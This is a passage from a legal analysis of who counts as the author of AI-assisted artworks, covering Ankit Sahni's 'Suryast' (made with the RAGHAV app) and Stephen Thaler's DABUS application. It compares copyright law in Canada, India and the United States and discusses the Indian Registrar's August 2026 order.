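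The Office asked about RAGHAV's legal status and cited two parts of the definition of "author" in India's Copyright Act. Under section 2(d)(iii), the author of an artistic work other than a photograph is the artist. Under section 2(d)(vi), the author of a computer-generated work is "the person who causes the work to be created". The US Copyright Act has no equivalent of section 2(d)(vi), which can give a work an author even if nobody drew or painted it.

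Sahni sent a 17-page reply on 8 December. He argued that the Registrar of Copyrights had no power to review a decision or withdraw a registration, because India's Copyright Act, unlike its trade mark and patent laws, does not expressly provide for review. In his view, the Registrar could only ask a high court to correct the register under section 50. He added that the Act does not define "person", and that India's general law on interpreting statutes uses the word broadly enough to include artificial and juristic persons, such as companies.

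His argument about procedure is stronger than his argument about RAGHAV. Even if the Registrar had no power to cancel the registration, that would not make RAGHAV a legal person. A broad definition of "person" covers companies because the law has already given them legal personality, and no Indian law had done that for a painting app.

It is unclear how the dispute ended. CIPPIC wrote in June 2025 that the registration was still publicly listed. Mishra (2026) says in an opinion column, *Who owns the machine's imagination?*, that the Office removed RAGHAV and left Sahni as the sole author. She cites no document, and her column of 12 September describes India's ruling on Stephen Thaler's AI picture as still awaited, although the Registrar had issued it twelve days earlier. CIPPIC's account is more reliable but older. The Office may have removed RAGHAV after June 2025, or it may never have acted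 on its notice.

### The August 2026 ruling

Thaler, who lost his American case over "A Recent Entrance to Paradise", had also applied to register the picture in India in May 2022. He named an AI system called DABUS as its author and himself as owner. When the application stalled, he went to court. The Delhi High Court's *Dr. Stephen L. Thaler versus Union of India & Anr* (2026) lists Sahni first among his advocates. Thyagarajan's *AI-generated work can get copyright but AI system cannot be author* reports that Sahni also represented him before the Copyright Office.

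On 31 August 2026 the Registrar, Unnat Pandit, rejected the application but accepted that the image was original. In the Indian Copyright Office's *Copyright Office Order* (2026), he wrote that originality and authorship are separate questions. The image could be original even though no human chose its final details, because nobody had fixed its arrangement of forms and colours in advance and there was no evidence that it copied an earlier work. It also had a human author under India's rule for computer-generated works, whereas Thaler's picture failed under American law because it had none.

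Pandit held that Thaler himself had caused the picture to be created. Thaler had built and configured DABUS, supplied photographs he had taken, chosen the accompanying text and started the process. DABUS performed the last step, but in Pandit's view authorship legally depends on who was responsible for the work's origin. Pandit offered Thaler the chance to name himself as author, and Thaler lost because he refused.

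Thaler's lawyers had also made a film argument like the one in Sahni's Canadian case. It was stronger in India, where the Act expressly makes a film's producer its author and the producer can be a company. Pandit still rejected it. He reasoned that Parliament had chosen an author separately for each kind of work, so a rule for films could not be applied to computer-generated pictures. A company is also already a legal person, whereas Thaler's side had conceded that DABUS was not. The Canadian judge does not have to follow this reasoning, but it would apply even more easily to Canada's statute, which calls the film company a "maker" rather than an author.

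Pandit explained his test by citing *Aalmuhammed v. Lee*, the Ninth Circuit case that the government could use against Sahni in Los Angeles. He used the case's idea of the author as a "mastermind" to find a human author behind a machine, but stressed that his conclusion rested on the Indian statute alone.

Pandit's order does not decide whether the "Suryast" registration stands, since he limited it to Thaler's application. Its reasoning would rule out RAGHAV as a co-author and probably favour Sahni, who took the photograph, chose the style and ran the app. But Sahni did not build RAGHAV, whereas Thaler had both built and used his system, so Pandit did not have to choose between a builder and a user. He did write that designing a system does not make someone the author of everything it produces, which makes the engineer Raghav Gupta a less likely author than Sahni.

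The originality of "Suryast" might also need closer examination, because the picture visibly adapts a photograph, though the photograph is Sahni's own. Pandit relied partly on the lack of any identified earlier work that Thaler's picture reproduced. If "Suryast" were found original, the Indian rule could make Sahni the author of all of it, including the brushstrokes. Under the US Copyright Office's 2025 report, he would be the author of at most the parts in which his photograph is still perceptible.

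According to BananaIP's *DABUS Can Create, but Can It Author?*, Pandit said Thaler could separately ask to have DABUS recorded only as the technological system that generated the picture. He did not promise to grant the request. A similar entry for RAGHAV would describe how "Suryast" was made without calling the app an author.

### Co-author in Canada, tool in the United States

| | Canada | India | United States |
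| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Authors named at first | Sahni and RAGHAV | Sahni and RAGHAV | Sahni and RAGHAV |
| Sahni's latest known position | RAGHAV is a co-author; if not, he is the sole author | RAGHAV can count as a "person" | He is the author, and RAGHAV is a tool |
| What the law looks for | An author's skill and judgment | Some creativity, and a person who caused the work | Human authorship and some creativity |
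| State of the picture | Registered; challenge awaiting a hearing | Still listed in June 2025; later status unclear | Refused; lawsuit pending |

Sahni's lawyers told the Canadian court in July 2025 that he could not claim to be the sole author. Ten months later his company sued in Los Angeles on the basis that he is the author. These positions conflict, and the differences between Canadian and U.S. law do not fully explain why. Canadian law does not require him to share credit with an app, and he would probably have a better case there if he stopped naming the app, RAGHAV, as co-author.

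His campaign explains more, since he told Managing IP that his goal was "to keep the AI-authorship debate alive" until policy or legislation changed. He can pursue that goal in Canada, where the certificate already names RAGHAV. In the United States, the Office had refused his application and insisting on a machine co-author would have hurt his chances, so his lawyer dropped RAGHAV in 2022. His work for Thaler is consistent with that goal, though a lawyer's arguments for a client are not evidence of what the lawyer believes.

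As in the American proceeding, the conflict is mostly about what to call the app's contribution, not about how the picture was made. But calling RAGHAV a mechanical tool damages Sahni's credibility, especially since his Canadian lawyers say it made decisions about colour and brushwork.

The judge in Los Angeles may not consider the Canadian papers, because they came after the Review Board's decision and so fall outside the administrative record. The government hardly needs them, since the record already contains Sahni's description of RAGHAV's contribution as independent and the US application that named RAGHAV.

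American courts can sometimes hold a party to a position it took in an earlier case, under a doctrine called judicial estoppel. In *New Hampshire v. Maine* (2001), the US Supreme Court wrote that one factor courts usually consider is whether the party persuaded a court to accept the earlier position. No Canadian court has accepted Sahni's position, so the doctrine is unlikely to hold his company to it now. That could change if the Federal Court ruled that RAGHAV was his co-author, but that seems improbable.

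The Canadian argument would most weaken a claim that Sahni is the author of the whole picture. It is compatible with a narrower claim to the photograph and its framing, because his lawyers credit those to him and the colours and strokes to RAGHAV. Kris Kashtanova made a similar distinction for "Rose Enigma".
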